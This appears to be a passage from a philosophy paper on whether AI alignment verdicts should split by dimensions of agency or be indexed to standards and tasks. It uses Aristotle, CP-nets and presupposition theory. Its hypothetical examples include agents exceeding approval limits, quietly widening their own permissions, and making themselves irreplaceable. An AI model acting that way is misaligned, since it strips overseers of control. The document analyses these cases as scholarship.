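A system without goals clearly can't plan or act on reasons, because it has nothing to plan for and nothing for its reasons to connect to. It is less obvious that such a system also lacks autonomy and efficacy. Dung considers a robot that selects its movements entirely at random. It needs no prompting or human help to affect its surroundings, so strictly speaking it might count as autonomous and efficacious. Under his rule, it still scores zero on both, because its behaviour has no systematic purpose and he thinks real independence from outside control arguably requires having goals of one's own.

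The argument for a single verdict then covers two cases. If a system has no goals, it is neither aligned nor misaligned in its goals or in how it uses its other capacities, because it has no other capacities to use. If it does have goals, the other dimensions only specify whether it can pursue them without prompting, in the physical world, over a long time, or for reasons it can endorse. These dimensions work like adverbs. A woman who drives to Leeds alone and overnight has made one journey, and if she was right to go, there may seem to be nothing else to judge.

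The step about missing goals is plausible. Suppose the random robot rolls through an open door and falls down the stairs. Its owner may be annoyed, but the robot wasn't trying to leave the room or to stay in it, so "misaligned" seems the wrong word. However, this only shows that no verdict applies on any dimension when a system has no goals, not that the verdicts on different dimensions agree when it has them.

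The step about adverbs is weaker, because the manner of doing something can be wrong when the aim is right. If the driver did ninety miles an hour on the motorway, she can be fined even if she was right to go to Leeds. Dung also holds that the other four dimensions are conceptually independent of one another, so a system could score high on any one, two or three of them and low on the rest. Two systems could therefore have the same goal and plan equally far ahead but differ in how much they do without asking. Somebody who wanted to be asked could complain about only one of them, as the finance director does about her invoice agent.

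A critic can try to turn every such complaint into one about goals. On this view, the director wanted the bills paid and wanted to approve the large ones first, so an agent that aims only at payment has the wrong goal. This redescription is always available, but it turns the verdict on goals into an overall verdict, which also covers how much the system may do alone, how far ahead it may look and what it may do about its own shutdown. It is also hard to say what would make the redescription correct. Dung's predictive test for goals doesn't help, because the director would expect exactly the same payments whether the agent had the wrong goal or had the right goal but pursued it too freely.

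Dung's independence claim is about levels, though, and doesn't guarantee that the verdicts are independent too. A rug's length and width can vary independently, but if the shop charges by the square metre, whether the rug costs too much depends on both.

### Horizon and permissions in a bakery

A bakery uses an AI agent to buy its flour. The agent's planning horizon may be short, covering only tomorrow's baking, or long, covering the next five years. Its permissions may be narrow, so that it drafts orders for the owner to approve, or wide, so that it has more autonomy and signs contracts without asking. Suppose the owner would accept all but one of the four combinations.

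| | Narrow permissions | Wide permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | acceptable | acceptable |
| Long horizon | acceptable | unacceptable |

She is happy for an agent to buy tomorrow's flour on its own, because its worst mistake is a day of bad bread, and she is happy to read a five-year plan before anyone acts on it. But an agent with a long horizon and wide permissions might sign a five-year contract with one mill at an excellent price, close her accounts with two smaller mills and give notice on a storeroom. Each step makes sense, and the agent is pursuing her goal of good flour at a low price. By the time she sees the plan, though, she has no other supplier and can't leave the contract without paying a penalty. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's condition on full autonomy similarly depends on efficacy.

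Suppose that being aligned overall means being aligned on each dimension. Let $H$ be the verdict on horizon and $P$ the verdict on permissions, so that the owner should accept an agent exactly when both are favourable. She accepts a long horizon with narrow permissions and a short horizon with wide permissions, so $H(\text{long})$ and $P(\text{wide})$ must both be favourable. An agent with a long horizon and wide permissions then gets two favourable verdicts, but she rejects it. No choice of $H$ and $P$ avoids this, because any such rule accepts every favourable horizon with every favourable level of permissions. The combinations it accepts therefore form a rectangle in the table, while the ones she accepts form an L.

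Other rules do better. Suppose that only a short horizon and only narrow permissions count as aligned, and that the agent is aligned overall if it is aligned on at least one dimension. That matches the table, but it means calling an agent misaligned on its horizon when it drafts long-range plans that the owner is glad to have. A weighted score also matches. Give the agent one point for a long horizon and one for wide permissions, and reject it if it has two:

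$$\text{acceptable} \iff h+p<2,\qquad h,p\in\{0,1\}.$$

The four totals are 0, 1, 1 and 2, so the score gets every case right, but its parts are no longer verdicts. In Britain, three penalty points for speeding don't disqualify a driver, though she may lose her licence if she reaches twelve. Similarly, a point for a long horizon isn't a finding of misalignment, because the owner doesn't object to a long horizon as such.

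### Verdicts that depend on the rest of the profile

Someone who favours separate verdicts can reply that each verdict may be conditional on the other dimensions. Ordinary preferences are often conditional, and *CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2011) proposes a way to represent them. It quotes Hansson, who told his wife that a round table would be better for their living room than a square one. He was comparing only tables of much the same height, wood and price.

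Such judgments are easiest to use when a person's preferences have a property called preferential independence. The idea comes from multi-attribute utility theory, which deals with choices between options that differ in several respects. Let $X$ be one feature, or a group of features, and let $Y$ be all the others. $X$ is preferentially independent of $Y$ if, for all values $x_1, x_2$ of $X$ and $y_1, y_2$ of $Y$,

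$$x_1y_1 \succeq x_2y_1 \quad\text{if and only if}\quad x_1y_2 \succeq x_2y_2,$$

where $\succeq$ means "is at least as good as". In other words, the ranking of the values of $X$ stays the same whatever the other features are, so long as those are held fixed. The person can rank the values of $X$ once and not worry about the rest.

In the bakery, horizon is preferentially independent of permissions if the owner ranks a short and a long horizon in the same order whether permissions are narrow or wide. Suppose she always prefers a short horizon, because any long plan ties her down a little, and always prefers narrow permissions. She can then say "shorter is better" without mentioning permissions. She also knows that a short horizon with narrow permissions is best and that a long horizon with wide permissions is worst. But as Boutilier and colleagues point out, separate rankings don't settle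 which of the two mixed options is better. They also don't settle whether either is good enough, so they don't give her a verdict. If her preferences met stronger conditions, she could give each dimension a weight and add the results, but she would then be using scores again.

Her preferences probably aren't independent in any case. She would prefer a long horizon if the agent only drafts orders, because she can ignore a bad five-year plan and profit from a good one, but a short horizon if it signs contracts. Similarly, in one of Boutilier and colleagues' examples, a diner prefers white wine with fish soup and red wine with vegetable soup, so the preferred wine depends on the soup. CP-nets are diagrams for such cases. For each feature, the person lists the other features that can affect her preferences about it, and gives a separate ranking for each combination of their values.

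Verdicts can take the same form. Both levels of permissions and a short horizon could count as aligned, while a long horizon counts as aligned if permissions are narrow and misaligned if they are wide. The agents that are aligned on both dimensions are then exactly the ones the owner accepts. The earlier proof doesn't rule this out, because it applies only if the verdict on horizon depends on horizon alone. Verdicts on how a system uses a capacity may already be conditional in this way. For example, signing for tomorrow's flour without asking is a good use of the agent's autonomy, but signing for five years of flour isn't.

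Conditional verdicts can reproduce the table, but they are less separate than they look. The owner could just as well count both horizons as aligned and wide permissions as misaligned given a long horizon. That also matches the table, so the table doesn't show which dimension is at fault. She might blame the permissions because she can change them in an afternoon, but that is a reason to start the repair there, not evidence that the misalignment is there.

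Conditional verdicts also take more work as more dimensions interact. Four dimensions with two levels each give sixteen possible profiles. A verdict on one dimension requires two entries if it is unconditional, four if it depends on one other dimension, and sixteen, one for each profile, if it depends on all three others. Filling in all sixteen means considering every whole system anyway, so conditional verdicts are worth having only if most dimensions don't interact.

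The conditions can also change because, as Dung points out, systems with little autonomy or efficacy may find ways to get more. An agent with a long horizon and narrow permissions might submit faultless contract drafts for three years, until the owner approves them without reading. Its formal permissions would be unchanged, but it would in effect be signing the contracts itself. A verdict of "aligned given narrow permissions" is not very reassuring if the agent's own behaviour can widen those permissions in practice.

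Even a verdict on goals may depend on the rest of the system's profile. Thorstad thinks that slight misalignment isn't enough to support predictions of catastrophe, but describes stronger kinds that might be enough. In one of them, "rapid swamping", a system values some goal so much that, by its own standards, a feasible amount of success could outweigh the harm of disempowering humanity. What is feasible depends on what the system can do and presumably on how far ahead it can plan. Two systems could value tea-drinking to the same excessive degree and still get different verdicts by this standard, if one could cover a continent with tea plantations and the other could only make tea for an office.

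### The unity of the virtues

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a person can have some good qualities without others. In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates asks the teacher Protagoras how justice, temperance, holiness, courage and wisdom are related to virtue. They might be parts of it as the nose and mouth are parts of a face, or as pieces of gold are parts of a lump, or they might all be names for one thing. Protagoras answers that they are like the parts of a face. He says each virtue has its own function, and someone can have one without having them all.

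As *The unity of the virtues in Aristotle, in Alexander of Aphrodisias* explains, the scholar Gregory Vlastos distinguished the claim that the virtues are a unity from the claim that having any one of them implies having all the others. If the second claim also held for dimensions of agency, it would be enough to support a single alignment verdict, because a system aligned on one dimension would have to be aligned on all of them.

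Aristotle argues for mutual implication in Book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. He starts from cleverness, the ability to achieve whatever goal one has set. Cleverness deserves praise if the goal is noble and is "mere smartness" if the goal is bad. Practical wisdom requires cleverness, but it also requires a correct view of what is worth aiming at, and he thinks wickedness distorts this view. He concludes that nobody can be practically wise without being good.

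Aristotle also argues the converse, that virtue in the strict sense involves practical wisdom. Children and animals can have natural virtues, such as boldness, but without reason these do harm, much as a strong body that moves without sight may fall badly. Since practical wisdom is a single quality, a person who has it has all the virtues. Aristotle grants that somebody may acquire one natural virtue before another, but denies this for the virtues that make a person good without qualification.

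Richard Ngo argues that the content of an AI system's goals matters as well as how much agency it has, which resembles Aristotle's point about cleverness. A highly agentic system might never seek influence over humans if its goal is to remain subordinate to them, while a system with few of Ngo's six traits of agency might seek it if power is its final goal. On this view, whether a long horizon or a detailed self-model is good or bad depends on what the system uses it for. This supports the claim that a system needs good goals to use its other capacities well. The argument also depends on the claim that a system with good goals will use all its other capacities well, which Ngo's point doesn't show.

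A modern version of Aristotle's argument tries to connect each virtue to all the others. McDowell, in *Virtue and Reason*, starts from the attractive idea that a virtue leads only to right conduct. Suppose a teacher raises a struggling pupil's exam mark out of sympathy, which is wrong because it is unfair to the rest of the class. If kindness leads only to right conduct, her sympathy wasn't fully the virtue of kindness, and a fully kind person must be able to tell when fairness matters more. The same reasoning applies to other pairs of virtues, and McDowell concludes that a person can't have the sensitivities that make up the particular virtues one by one. Wolf (2007), in *Moral Psychology and the Unity of the Virtues*, defends a qualified version of the thesis. She argues that virtue involves knowledge of what matters, and that because this knowledge is holistic, having one virtue perfectly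 requires the knowledge that the others require.

The standard objection is that people aren't like this. Wolf herself says that what we observe seems to contradict the thesis at every turn. *Aristotle's Attainable and Attributable Phronimos* (Drefcinski, 2025) reviews the critics. Peter Geach called the doctrine "odious and preposterous" because someone can be courageous and also intemperate. Philippa Foot and Alasdair MacIntyre thought that people can use virtues for wicked ends. Richard Kraut and Elizabeth Telfer objected that a person could be virtuous in some areas and merely continent in others, doing the right thing while wanting to do something else.

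Other critics attack the premise about right conduct, and Bailey writes in *What Knowledge Is Necessary for Virtue?* that opponents often target the argument that starts from it. Sreenivasan (2009) argues in *Disunity of Virtue* that there is more to morality than virtue, because there are moral considerations to which no virtue is characteristically sensitive. If so, a person could have a virtue and still act wrongly, and her mistake wouldn't show that she lacked a virtue.

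The unity argument applies to a machine only if its decisions about when to ask, what to give up now for a later gain and what to do with facts about itself all come from a single grasp of what its principals want. An agent that spends no more than £5,000 because the bank blocks larger payments doesn't show this grasp. Aristotle similarly held that people who do what the law requires unwillingly or out of ignorance aren't thereby just. A trained habit of asking is closer to what he called a natural virtue. It can exist without the other virtues, and it can do harm, as when the bakery's agent waits for permission to move the flour while the storeroom floods.

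"Aligned" would also have to mean that the system never goes wrong on that dimension. This is closer to Carlsmith's full alignment than to his practical alignment, which covers only the inputs the system actually receives. An agent can handle timing perfectly and approval badly if it never meets a case where its timing depends on the owner's approval. The dimensions must also interact, as they do in the bakery example, because otherwise good conduct on one would never require sensitivity to another.

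Christiano's definition meets the single-source condition most easily. If being aligned is trying to do what a person wants, then one motive governs how the system uses all its capacities. But that motive isn't enough for practical wisdom, which also requires finding the right means. Christiano's assistant with the apples is aligned by his definition but would fall short of Aristotle's standard.

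Even a machine that met all these conditions could be neither aligned nor misaligned on a dimension where it had no capacity. Aristotle says that the nutritive part of the soul, which handles growth and feeding, has no virtue of the relevant kind, because nothing is in its power to do or not to do. He doesn't count this against anyone's goodness. Similarly, a system without a self-model could be aligned on every other dimension and neither aligned nor misaligned on self-modelling. The unity thesis would then imply only that the verdicts that do apply to the system must agree.

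Defenders of the thesis disagree about whether it applies to actual people. Drefcinski reports that Daniel Russell accepts it as a model of ideal virtue but finds it "wildly implausible" as a claim about individuals. If Russell's position were applied to AI, an ideally aligned system would be aligned on every dimension where it had a verdict, but an existing system could be aligned on one and misaligned on another. Drefcinski replies that actual people can have all the virtues, because virtue comes in degrees and nobody needs to be as temperate as she is brave. A system could likewise be aligned on every dimension but more firmly on some than on others, and a single verdict would not show this difference.

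Neera Badhwar proposes a more limited unity, in which the virtues go together within an area of practical concern but not across areas. The bakery's agent might then get everything right when it buys flour, including its aims, timing and requests for approval, but get most of it wrong when the owner asks it to hire a baker. On that view, the verdict on the agent would vary by task but be the same for every dimension within a task.

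## The case for indexing verdicts to standards and tasks instead

If a bakery's AI agent is good at buying flour and bad at hiring bakers, anyone who calls it "aligned" has to say which task they mean. They may also have to say whom it is aligned with, since the bakery's owner and a mill that loses the contract could disagree. They may need to name a standard too, since a purchase can be cheap and legal but unfair. They can specify all of this without mentioning a dimension of agency, and perhaps "aligned" needs no further qualification. Similarly, whether it is legal to drive at seventy depends on the country and the road, and we can answer that without dividing the driver into separate faculties.

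The three-place verdict already names a target. This proposal would specify the target more finely and drop the dimension. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) takes a step in this direction by proposing to align many systems, each with the norms that people agree it should follow, rather than one powerful system with humanity's preferences. *Positive Alignment* (2026) presents this as a matter of social roles and functions. An AI maths tutor and an AI debt collector would then have to meet different standards, even if both used the same language model.

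### Baum's aims, scopes and constituencies

*Disentangling AI Alignment* (Baum 2025) gives the most detailed version of this approach. Its three axes are dimensions of the judgment, not of the system's agency.

- The *aim* is the kind of demand on the system. Baum's main examples are safety, ethicality, legality and instrumental effectiveness, which is success in achieving the goals it has been set.
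- The *scope* is either the outcome or the execution, meaning how the system brought the outcome about.
- The *constituency* is whoever the system has to satisfy, either an individual or a group such as society at large.

To argue for separate aims, Baum imagines that everyone accepts the one correct moral theory and builds it into household robots. The Jones family sends its robot to do the weekly shopping, but it never returns because it has gone to build wells for the people in greatest need, as the theory requires. The robot is aligned with morality but not with what the Joneses wanted. A system can also be safe without being moral. Terrorists might own a system that finds and attacks weak points in power stations and never malfunctions in its intended use. Baum counts that system as safe, because safety on this account means robustness against harmful malfunctions, but nobody would call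 it ethical.

A restaurant booking illustrates the other two axes. Peter tells his assistant program, Adam, to book a table at his wife's favourite restaurant, and Adam does. The outcome is what Peter wanted, but if Adam got the table by threatening the shift manager, the execution may be misaligned. If Peter approves of threats, Adam is aligned with him in both outcome and execution but still seriously violates society's expectations.

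Within an aim $Y$, such as ethicality, an evaluator picks a particular standard $X$, such as utilitarianism. The system's degree of alignment then rises with the proportion of its behaviour that meets the standard:

$$\frac{\text{behaviour consistent with } X}{\text{all behaviour in contexts relevant to } X}.$$

This taxonomy covers the invoice agent without using an agency profile. When the agent pays the £9,000 bill without asking, the right supplier gets the right amount on time, so the outcome is aligned with what the finance director wants but the execution isn't. A defender of separate verdicts would describe the same split as aligned on goal-directedness and misaligned on autonomy.

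Baum also wants a notion of alignment "all things considered", meaning success across all the normative domains even when they conflict, but grants that philosophers dispute whether any such overall "ought" exists and that it may be impossible for a system to meet all the standards together. Steingrüber and Baum (2025) explain in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* that reaching an overall verdict would require identifying the relevant reasons in each domain, measuring their strength and combining them. Their example is standing in the middle of an escalator, where politeness may matter as well as morality and law. Some people think moral reasons always outweigh other reasons and others don't, so even people who agreed within every domain could disagree about the overall verdict.

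### Aligned for whom, and what is aligned?

*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) treats alignment as a relational judgment, using a structure from the economics of delegation, in which a principal hands a task to an agent and can't fully check what the agent does. Misalignment can come from the agent's objectives, from gaps in what the principal knows, or from conflicts between principals. Software that predicts where crime will happen can go wrong in all three ways. Its developers train it on arrest records, which reflect where police have patrolled more than where crimes occurred. Residents can't inspect the software, and it may serve the police department better than the residents of the areas where it sends officers.

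LaCroix infers that misalignment is always relative to some principal or group of principals, and that alignment without qualification (complete on every axis for every relevant principal) is incoherent for sufficiently complex systems. "Impossible" seems a better word than "incoherent", because we can understand what such alignment would require even if no sufficiently complex system could achieve it. LaCroix allows that narrow systems with easily formalised objectives, such as the protein-folding program AlphaFold, come close to unqualified alignment.

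The part about knowledge is harder to accept as a claim about alignment. According to LaCroix, a system with a perfectly specified objective can still fail to be aligned if nobody can monitor or verify its outputs. If so, a developer could make a system more aligned by publishing its logs, without changing anything it does. It would be more natural to say that the logs help people find out whether the system is aligned.

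Even if every verdict must specify a principal, it may need to specify more. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, by Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), sorts research into three ideals that differ in both what is aligned and what it is aligned with. Researchers who want to avoid an AI takeover are trying to align what a future highly capable system optimises for, and almost any target short of takeover would be an improvement. Those concerned with social harm want to align deployed systems in realistic settings with an outside normative standard. Those who want reliable tools are trying to align measurable behaviour with developers' intentions.

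These ideals can conflict. Training a model to make fewer false claims reduces the social harm of misinformation. But it also makes the model more competent, and people who fear a takeover may object unless specific safeguards come with it. As the earlier disagreement over a vision model showed, naming the standard isn't always enough, so a verdict must also specify something about the system. That needn't be a dimension of agency, though what a system optimises for is very close to goal-directedness.

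### Measuring misalignment in a shop

Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, turn the relational view into arithmetic. Each agent, human or artificial, has at most one goal in each problem area, and a weight $w$ from 0 to 1 for how much the area matters to it. Each pair of goals has a conflict value $c$, also from 0 to 1. The misalignment between agents $i$ and $j$ in that area is

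$$c_{ij}\sqrt{w_i w_j},$$

and the score for a group is the average over all its pairs.

Their worked example assigns illustrative weights to the goals of a customer, a retailer and the retailer's recommender system. For household goods, the customer wants to avoid impulse buying (0.6), the retailer wants to sell its stock (0.7), and the recommender maximises the value of the basket at checkout (1.0).

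| Pair | Conflict | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Customer and retailer | 0.5 | $0.5\sqrt{0.6\times0.7}\approx0.32$ |
| Customer and recommender | 0.9 | $0.9\sqrt{0.6\times1.0}\approx0.70$ |
| Retailer and recommender | 0.3 | $0.3\sqrt{0.7\times1.0}\approx0.25$ |

The recommender's average score is 0.42 in one area and 0.09 in the other, groceries, where the customer wants convenience at a low price and every conflict value is only 0.1. Kierans and colleagues also report the mean of the two areas, 0.26, but the separate scores are more informative because the recommender helps the customer with her weekly shop but late at night sells her clearance decorations that she later returns.

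If the recommender stopped suggesting decorations and started ordering them with her saved card, it would still maximise checkout value, and she would still want to avoid impulse buying. If the conflict value depends only on those two goals, the score would stay at 0.42, although most customers would think something had gone badly wrong. An evaluator could fix this by adding a problem area for who places the orders. For cases of persuasion, Kierans and colleagues suggest adding goals such as "Mind my own business" and "Intervene where there is opportunity to do good". But these goals are about how much an agent should do unasked, so they reintroduce autonomy as a goal.

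### How far a verdict carries from one task to another

The scores for groceries and decorations differ because of the input numbers. Whether real systems vary this much between tasks is an empirical question, and two recent papers suggest different answers.

*Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026) distinguishes identifying the right task from being able to do it. In a shopping test, all 14 models could do the underlying task about equally well, but their scores for identifying it varied almost threefold. Models that identified the right task in one domain also tended to do so in others. If that holds generally, a verdict from one task is evidence about the next, and people who restrict every verdict to a single task ignore some of that evidence.

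Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, found much less consistency when they tested nine models in three simulated jobs. In one, an agent monitoring a factory detects a chemical leak, and an engineer asks it to enter a code that would intervene, but its instructions forbid this without a manager's approval. The other two jobs involve selling an upgrade to a confused elderly customer and answering a question about a bank's data policy. They wrote each dilemma with five wordings and five levels of stakes, and ran each of the 25 versions 100 times. With the stakes held fixed, changing the wording shifted how often a model took the action by up to 99 percentage points. Doing well in one job didn't predict doing well in another.

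The results may well be compatible, because finding out what somebody wants is a different skill from making the same moral choice however a prompt describes the case. A model might do the first reliably across tasks but not the second. How much an evaluator needs to restrict a verdict to a task would then depend on the standard, and she could only find out by testing. The restriction would mainly reflect how far the evidence generalizes, rather than what "aligned" means.

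### Autonomy under another name?

The standards people use often concern authority. According to *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026), practitioners who decide whether to use a language model think less about its capability than about its role, what it may decide, who is accountable and how they will oversee it. *Scopes of Alignment* (Varshney, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a firm whose code of conduct requires a manager's approval before anyone books air tickets. The paper proposes restricting alignment by competence (knowledge, skills or behaviour), by whether it holds in all contexts or only some, and by audience, from one person to everybody. Under this scheme, the air ticket rule concerns behaviour and holds only in a particular context. The scheme doesn't include dimensions of agency, but a rule about what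 an agent may do without approval looks a lot like a rule about autonomy.

A verdict on whether an agent stays within its authority is partly a verdict on its autonomy. To check whether the invoice agent stays within its authority, the director has to look at what it does without asking her, which is also what she would look at to judge its autonomy. But the verdict on authority compares an agent's conduct with what it is permitted to do, and acting unasked is only some of that conduct. If she raises the agent's limit to £10,000, the £9,000 payment falls within its authority, although the agent is exactly as autonomous as before. And a chat model on a shop's website, asked about a refund, might reply that the refund is approved when it has no power to approve one. That reply exceeds its authority, but the model only answered a question, so it showed no autonomy on Dung's definition.

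Baum's taxonomy depends on autonomy in a different way. It applies to artificial agents, which Baum defines as systems that act autonomously and successfully enough to achieve goals without continuous commands. Autonomy is not one of the taxonomy's axes partly because every system it covers must already have some.

### When the system lacks what the standard needs

Many standards apply to systems with very little agency. The survey *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) identifies a cluster of 17 papers that treat alignment as reliability in conversation, which requires a model to get its facts right and not contradict itself from one turn to the next. A chat model can pass or fail that test without taking the initiative. LaCroix holds that AI systems have no inherent values, only objectives that people program, so software for predicting crime can be misaligned with residents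 even if it only colours in a map.

Other standards do presuppose some agency. Jha and colleagues define "preference alignment" as having preference-like states that are desirable by some normative standard. A system with no such states isn't aligned by this definition, but the definition leaves open whether it is misaligned or neither.

Baum's definitions give an odder result for the chat model with no tools if the chosen standard governs only what a system does on its own initiative. The model does nothing on its own initiative, so the proportion of its behaviours that meet the standard is 0/0 and its degree of alignment is undefined. But Baum also calls a system perfectly aligned if every behaviour in the relevant contexts meets the standard, which is trivially true of a system with no relevant behaviour. The model is then perfectly aligned even though its degree of alignment is undefined.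 An evaluator can avoid this conflict by treating every conversation as relevant, but the model then gets a perfect score only because it never acts on its own initiative, and an inert object would score just as well.

The model from the shop example has a similar gap, because Kierans and colleagues assume that having no goal conflicts with nothing. If the recommender had no goal for household goods, both of its conflicts would disappear and the group's score would fall from 0.42 to 0.11. If the evaluator left the recommender out of the group, the score would be 0.32, which is the misalignment between the customer and the retailer. So a missing goal lowers the score as much as a perfectly compatible one would. Kierans and colleagues say that users of the model may assign conflict values to missing goals, but the model would then treat the absence as a fault and still not return "no verdict".

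Libert and colleagues think that verdicts can fail to apply whatever the standard is. They argue that every target presupposes that a system has a coherent policy, meaning that its choice can change with a morally relevant difference but not with a rewording of the case. Their four tests require that a system keep its choice when only the wording changes, not switch back and forth as the stakes rise, not choose as if at random, and not pick an option when everyone involved prefers another that the relevant authorities allow. None of the nine models passed across all three jobs. They conclude that alignment may not yet meaningfully apply to agents built on language models.

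This conclusion seems too strong for a rule about approval. If the monitoring agent waits for the manager under one wording and enters the code under another, it has broken its instructions in the second case. The manager can say so without first deciding whether the agent has a policy. The conclusion is more plausible for standards that require a system to act *from* a principle, because an agent that changes its behavior with the wording may have no principle to act from.

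### Keeping both indices

The two ways of restricting a verdict can be combined. The simplest method is to give a separate verdict for every combination, but this quickly produces too many. Baum's four main aims, two scopes and two constituencies make sixteen combinations. With four dimensions of agency, a single task would have sixty-four verdicts, many of them blank or repetitive.

It is more economical to let the standard supply the content of the verdict and the agency profile decide whether there is one. For each standard $X$, let $R(X)$ be the capacities that a system needs before its conduct can count as meeting or breaching it. Then, for a system $s$ and a task $k$:

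$$V(s,X,k)=\begin{cases}\text{no verdict} & \text{if } s \text{ lacks a capacity in } R(X),\\ \text{aligned or misaligned} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If X is factual accuracy, $R(X)$ might include only the ability to make statements. If X is "doesn't hide its aims from its overseers", $R(X)$ would include having aims and some self-modelling. "Aligned on self-modelling" would then be shorthand for meeting the standards that require a self-model.

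Someone who wants only standards could reject even this much. The invoice agent has complied every evening so far with the rule "doesn't resist being shut down", so the director could record a pass and add a note that the agent has no concept of shutdown. But if the note is reason enough to withdraw the pass, the verdict already depends on the profile. If it isn't, the director loses the reminder to test the agent after an upgrade.

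Keeping only the dimensions would lose more. The director couldn't tell from "misaligned on autonomy" whose limit the agent exceeded, or whether it broke the law or only her instructions. Some standards also span several dimensions. An agent might spend a year quietly becoming the only one who understood the firm's accounts, so that nobody could replace it. This would require a long planning horizon, considerable autonomy and an idea of itself as replaceable. The director could state the rule it broke in one sentence, but she would have to record the breach under three dimensions or choose one arbitrarily.

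## What it means for a verdict to lapse

The invoice agent has no belief that anybody can shut it down. Suppose its developer tells the finance director that the agent is aligned on shutdown. She could call this false, because the agent has no attitude to shutdown that could match her wishes. She could call it true, because the agent has never resisted shutdown. Or she could say that the question doesn't arise. Philosophers of language have argued for over a century about a sentence with much the same problem.

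### The present King of France

France has no king, so what should we make of "The present King of France is bald"? Russell (1905), in *On Denoting*, called it "plainly false". On his analysis, anyone who utters it claims that exactly one person is King of France and that this person is bald:

$$\exists x\,\big(K(x)\wedge \forall y\,(K(y)\rightarrow y=x)\wedge B(x)\big).$$

"The King of France is bald" is false because France has no king. Its negation is more puzzling. The King wouldn't be on a list of everything that is bald or on a list of everything that isn't, although it seems that he must be either bald or not bald. Russell's solution was that "The King of France is not bald" has two readings. It is false if it means that France has a king who isn't bald, and true if it only denies that France has a bald king.

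P. F. Strawson replied in 1950 that such a sentence can be neither true nor false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) gives a definition based on his idea. One sentence presupposes another if the second is true whenever the first is either true or false. "The King of France is bald" presupposes that France has a king. Because France has no king, the question of whether he is bald doesn't arise.

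Both treatments carry over to the agent. Let $M$ be the claim that the agent represents its own shutdown, and $G$ the claim that what it does about shutdown suits the director. In Russell's style, the two verdicts are

$$\text{aligned}: M\wedge G,\qquad \text{misaligned}: M\wedge\neg G.$$

If $M$ is absent, both verdicts are false on Russell's account, and neither is true or false on Strawson's. Either way, the agent is neither aligned nor misaligned, so the idea of a lapse doesn't depend on who was right. Tensmeyer reports in *Truth and Logical Structure in Strawson's Early Work* that Russell later called his disagreement with Strawson about the word "false" "purely a verbal question". It would be a mistake to conclude that the agent is misaligned because it is false that it is aligned, just as it would be wrong to conclude that the King of France has hair because it is false that he is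 bald.

An advantage of Russell's version is that it requires no change to logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Category Mistakes* sets out an argument by Timothy Williamson against claims that are neither true nor false. If someone claims that $p$, it seems obvious that the claim is true if and only if $p$, and false if and only if not $p$. Suppose it is neither. Since it isn't true, not $p$. Since it isn't false, not not $p$. That is a contradiction, so anyone who thinks some claims are neither true nor false must give up one of the two principles. Some philosophers do, often because of the liar paradox. An evaluator of AI systems doesn't have to, because she can follow Russell and call both verdicts false.

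Strawson later softened his view. In 1964 he thought it natural to call "Jones spent the morning at the local swimming pool" false if there is no local pool, because the sentence is about Jones's morning, not the pool. Even the sentence about the bald king may seem false if it answers a request for examples of famous bald people. Similarly, if an auditor asks which of the firm's agents are aligned about shutdown and somebody names the invoice agent, "No, not that one" is a natural reply. If she asks specifically about the invoice agent, it is more natural to say that the question doesn't arise.

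### Why the number two isn't green

Unlike the King of France, the invoice agent exists, but it lacks a feature that the verdict needs. It is more like the number two in "The number two is green". Gilbert Ryle called such sentences category mistakes, and in the mid-twentieth century most philosophers thought they were meaningless. One objection is that "The thing I am thinking about is green" clearly has a meaning, and keeps it even if the speaker happens to be thinking about the number two. A lapsed verdict has a meaning too, since "It is aligned about its own shutdown" could be true of next year's version of the agent.

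"The number two is green" sounds odd, and so does "The number two isn't green". The philosopher Ofra Magidor, in *Category Mistakes*, explains the oddity by presupposition. If "is green" presupposes that its subject has a colour, both sentences sound odd because the number two has none. If the first sentence were odd only because it is obviously false, the second should sound obviously true.

Magidor also argues that these presuppositions are specific. "Is green" presupposes that its subject has a colour, whatever kind of thing the subject is. It need not be a physical object, since a philosopher of perception can say without oddity that afterimages have colours too and that this one is green. Similarly, "aligned about its own shutdown" presupposes that a system takes some account of its own shutdown, not that it is a person or even that it has a rich self-model. The invoice agent has a self-model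 of a sort, but the verdict on shutdown still lapses.

On Robert Stalnaker's theory, presupposition depends on what people in a conversation take for granted. "The priest is pregnant" can sound like a category mistake to people who assume that all priests are men, and ordinary to others. The theory explains well when a sentence sounds odd, but whether an alignment verdict lapses has to depend on facts about the system. The director may wrongly assume that her agent has no notion of shutdown, in which case the agent is aligned or misaligned without her realising it.

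*The Presuppositional Account of Category Mistakes* objects that Magidor's theory doesn't explain every category mistake. That may be true, but the argument for lapsed verdicts requires only that "aligned" carry a presupposition, and we can check whether it does.

### Negating the verdict and asking about it

Linguists test for a presupposition by negating a sentence, or turning it into a question, and checking what people still infer. "It's the knave that stole the tarts" implies both that somebody stole the tarts and that the knave did something illegal. "It isn't the knave that stole the tarts" still implies a theft, and so does "Is it the knave that stole the tarts?" Neither implies that the knave did anything illegal. So the speaker of the first sentence presupposes the theft, while the knave's guilt is part of what she asserts.

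From "The invoice agent is aligned about its own shutdown," most listeners would infer that the agent takes some account of shutdown and that it will let the director turn it off. If the developer says instead that the agent *isn't* aligned about its own shutdown, they still infer that it takes account of shutdown, but will probably suppose that it resists, or would like to. From the question "Is it aligned about its own shutdown?" they would also infer that it takes account of shutdown, but not that it will comply. A developer who knows that the agent has no notion of shutdown would correct the question before answering yes or no. The verdict therefore presupposes that the agent takes account of shutdown, but not that it will comply. In general, the capacities in $R(X)$, which a system needs before it can meet or breach a standard, should be those that a verdict by that standard presupposes.

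Both the negation test and the question test are worth running because some inferences survive only one of them. "The pie isn't tasty" suggests that the speaker has tried the pie, but "Is the pie tasty?" suggests that she hasn't. "The agent isn't aligned about its own shutdown" similarly suggests that somebody has examined it, but "Is the agent aligned about its own shutdown?" doesn't. So an alignment verdict presupposes that there is something to examine, but not that anybody has examined it.

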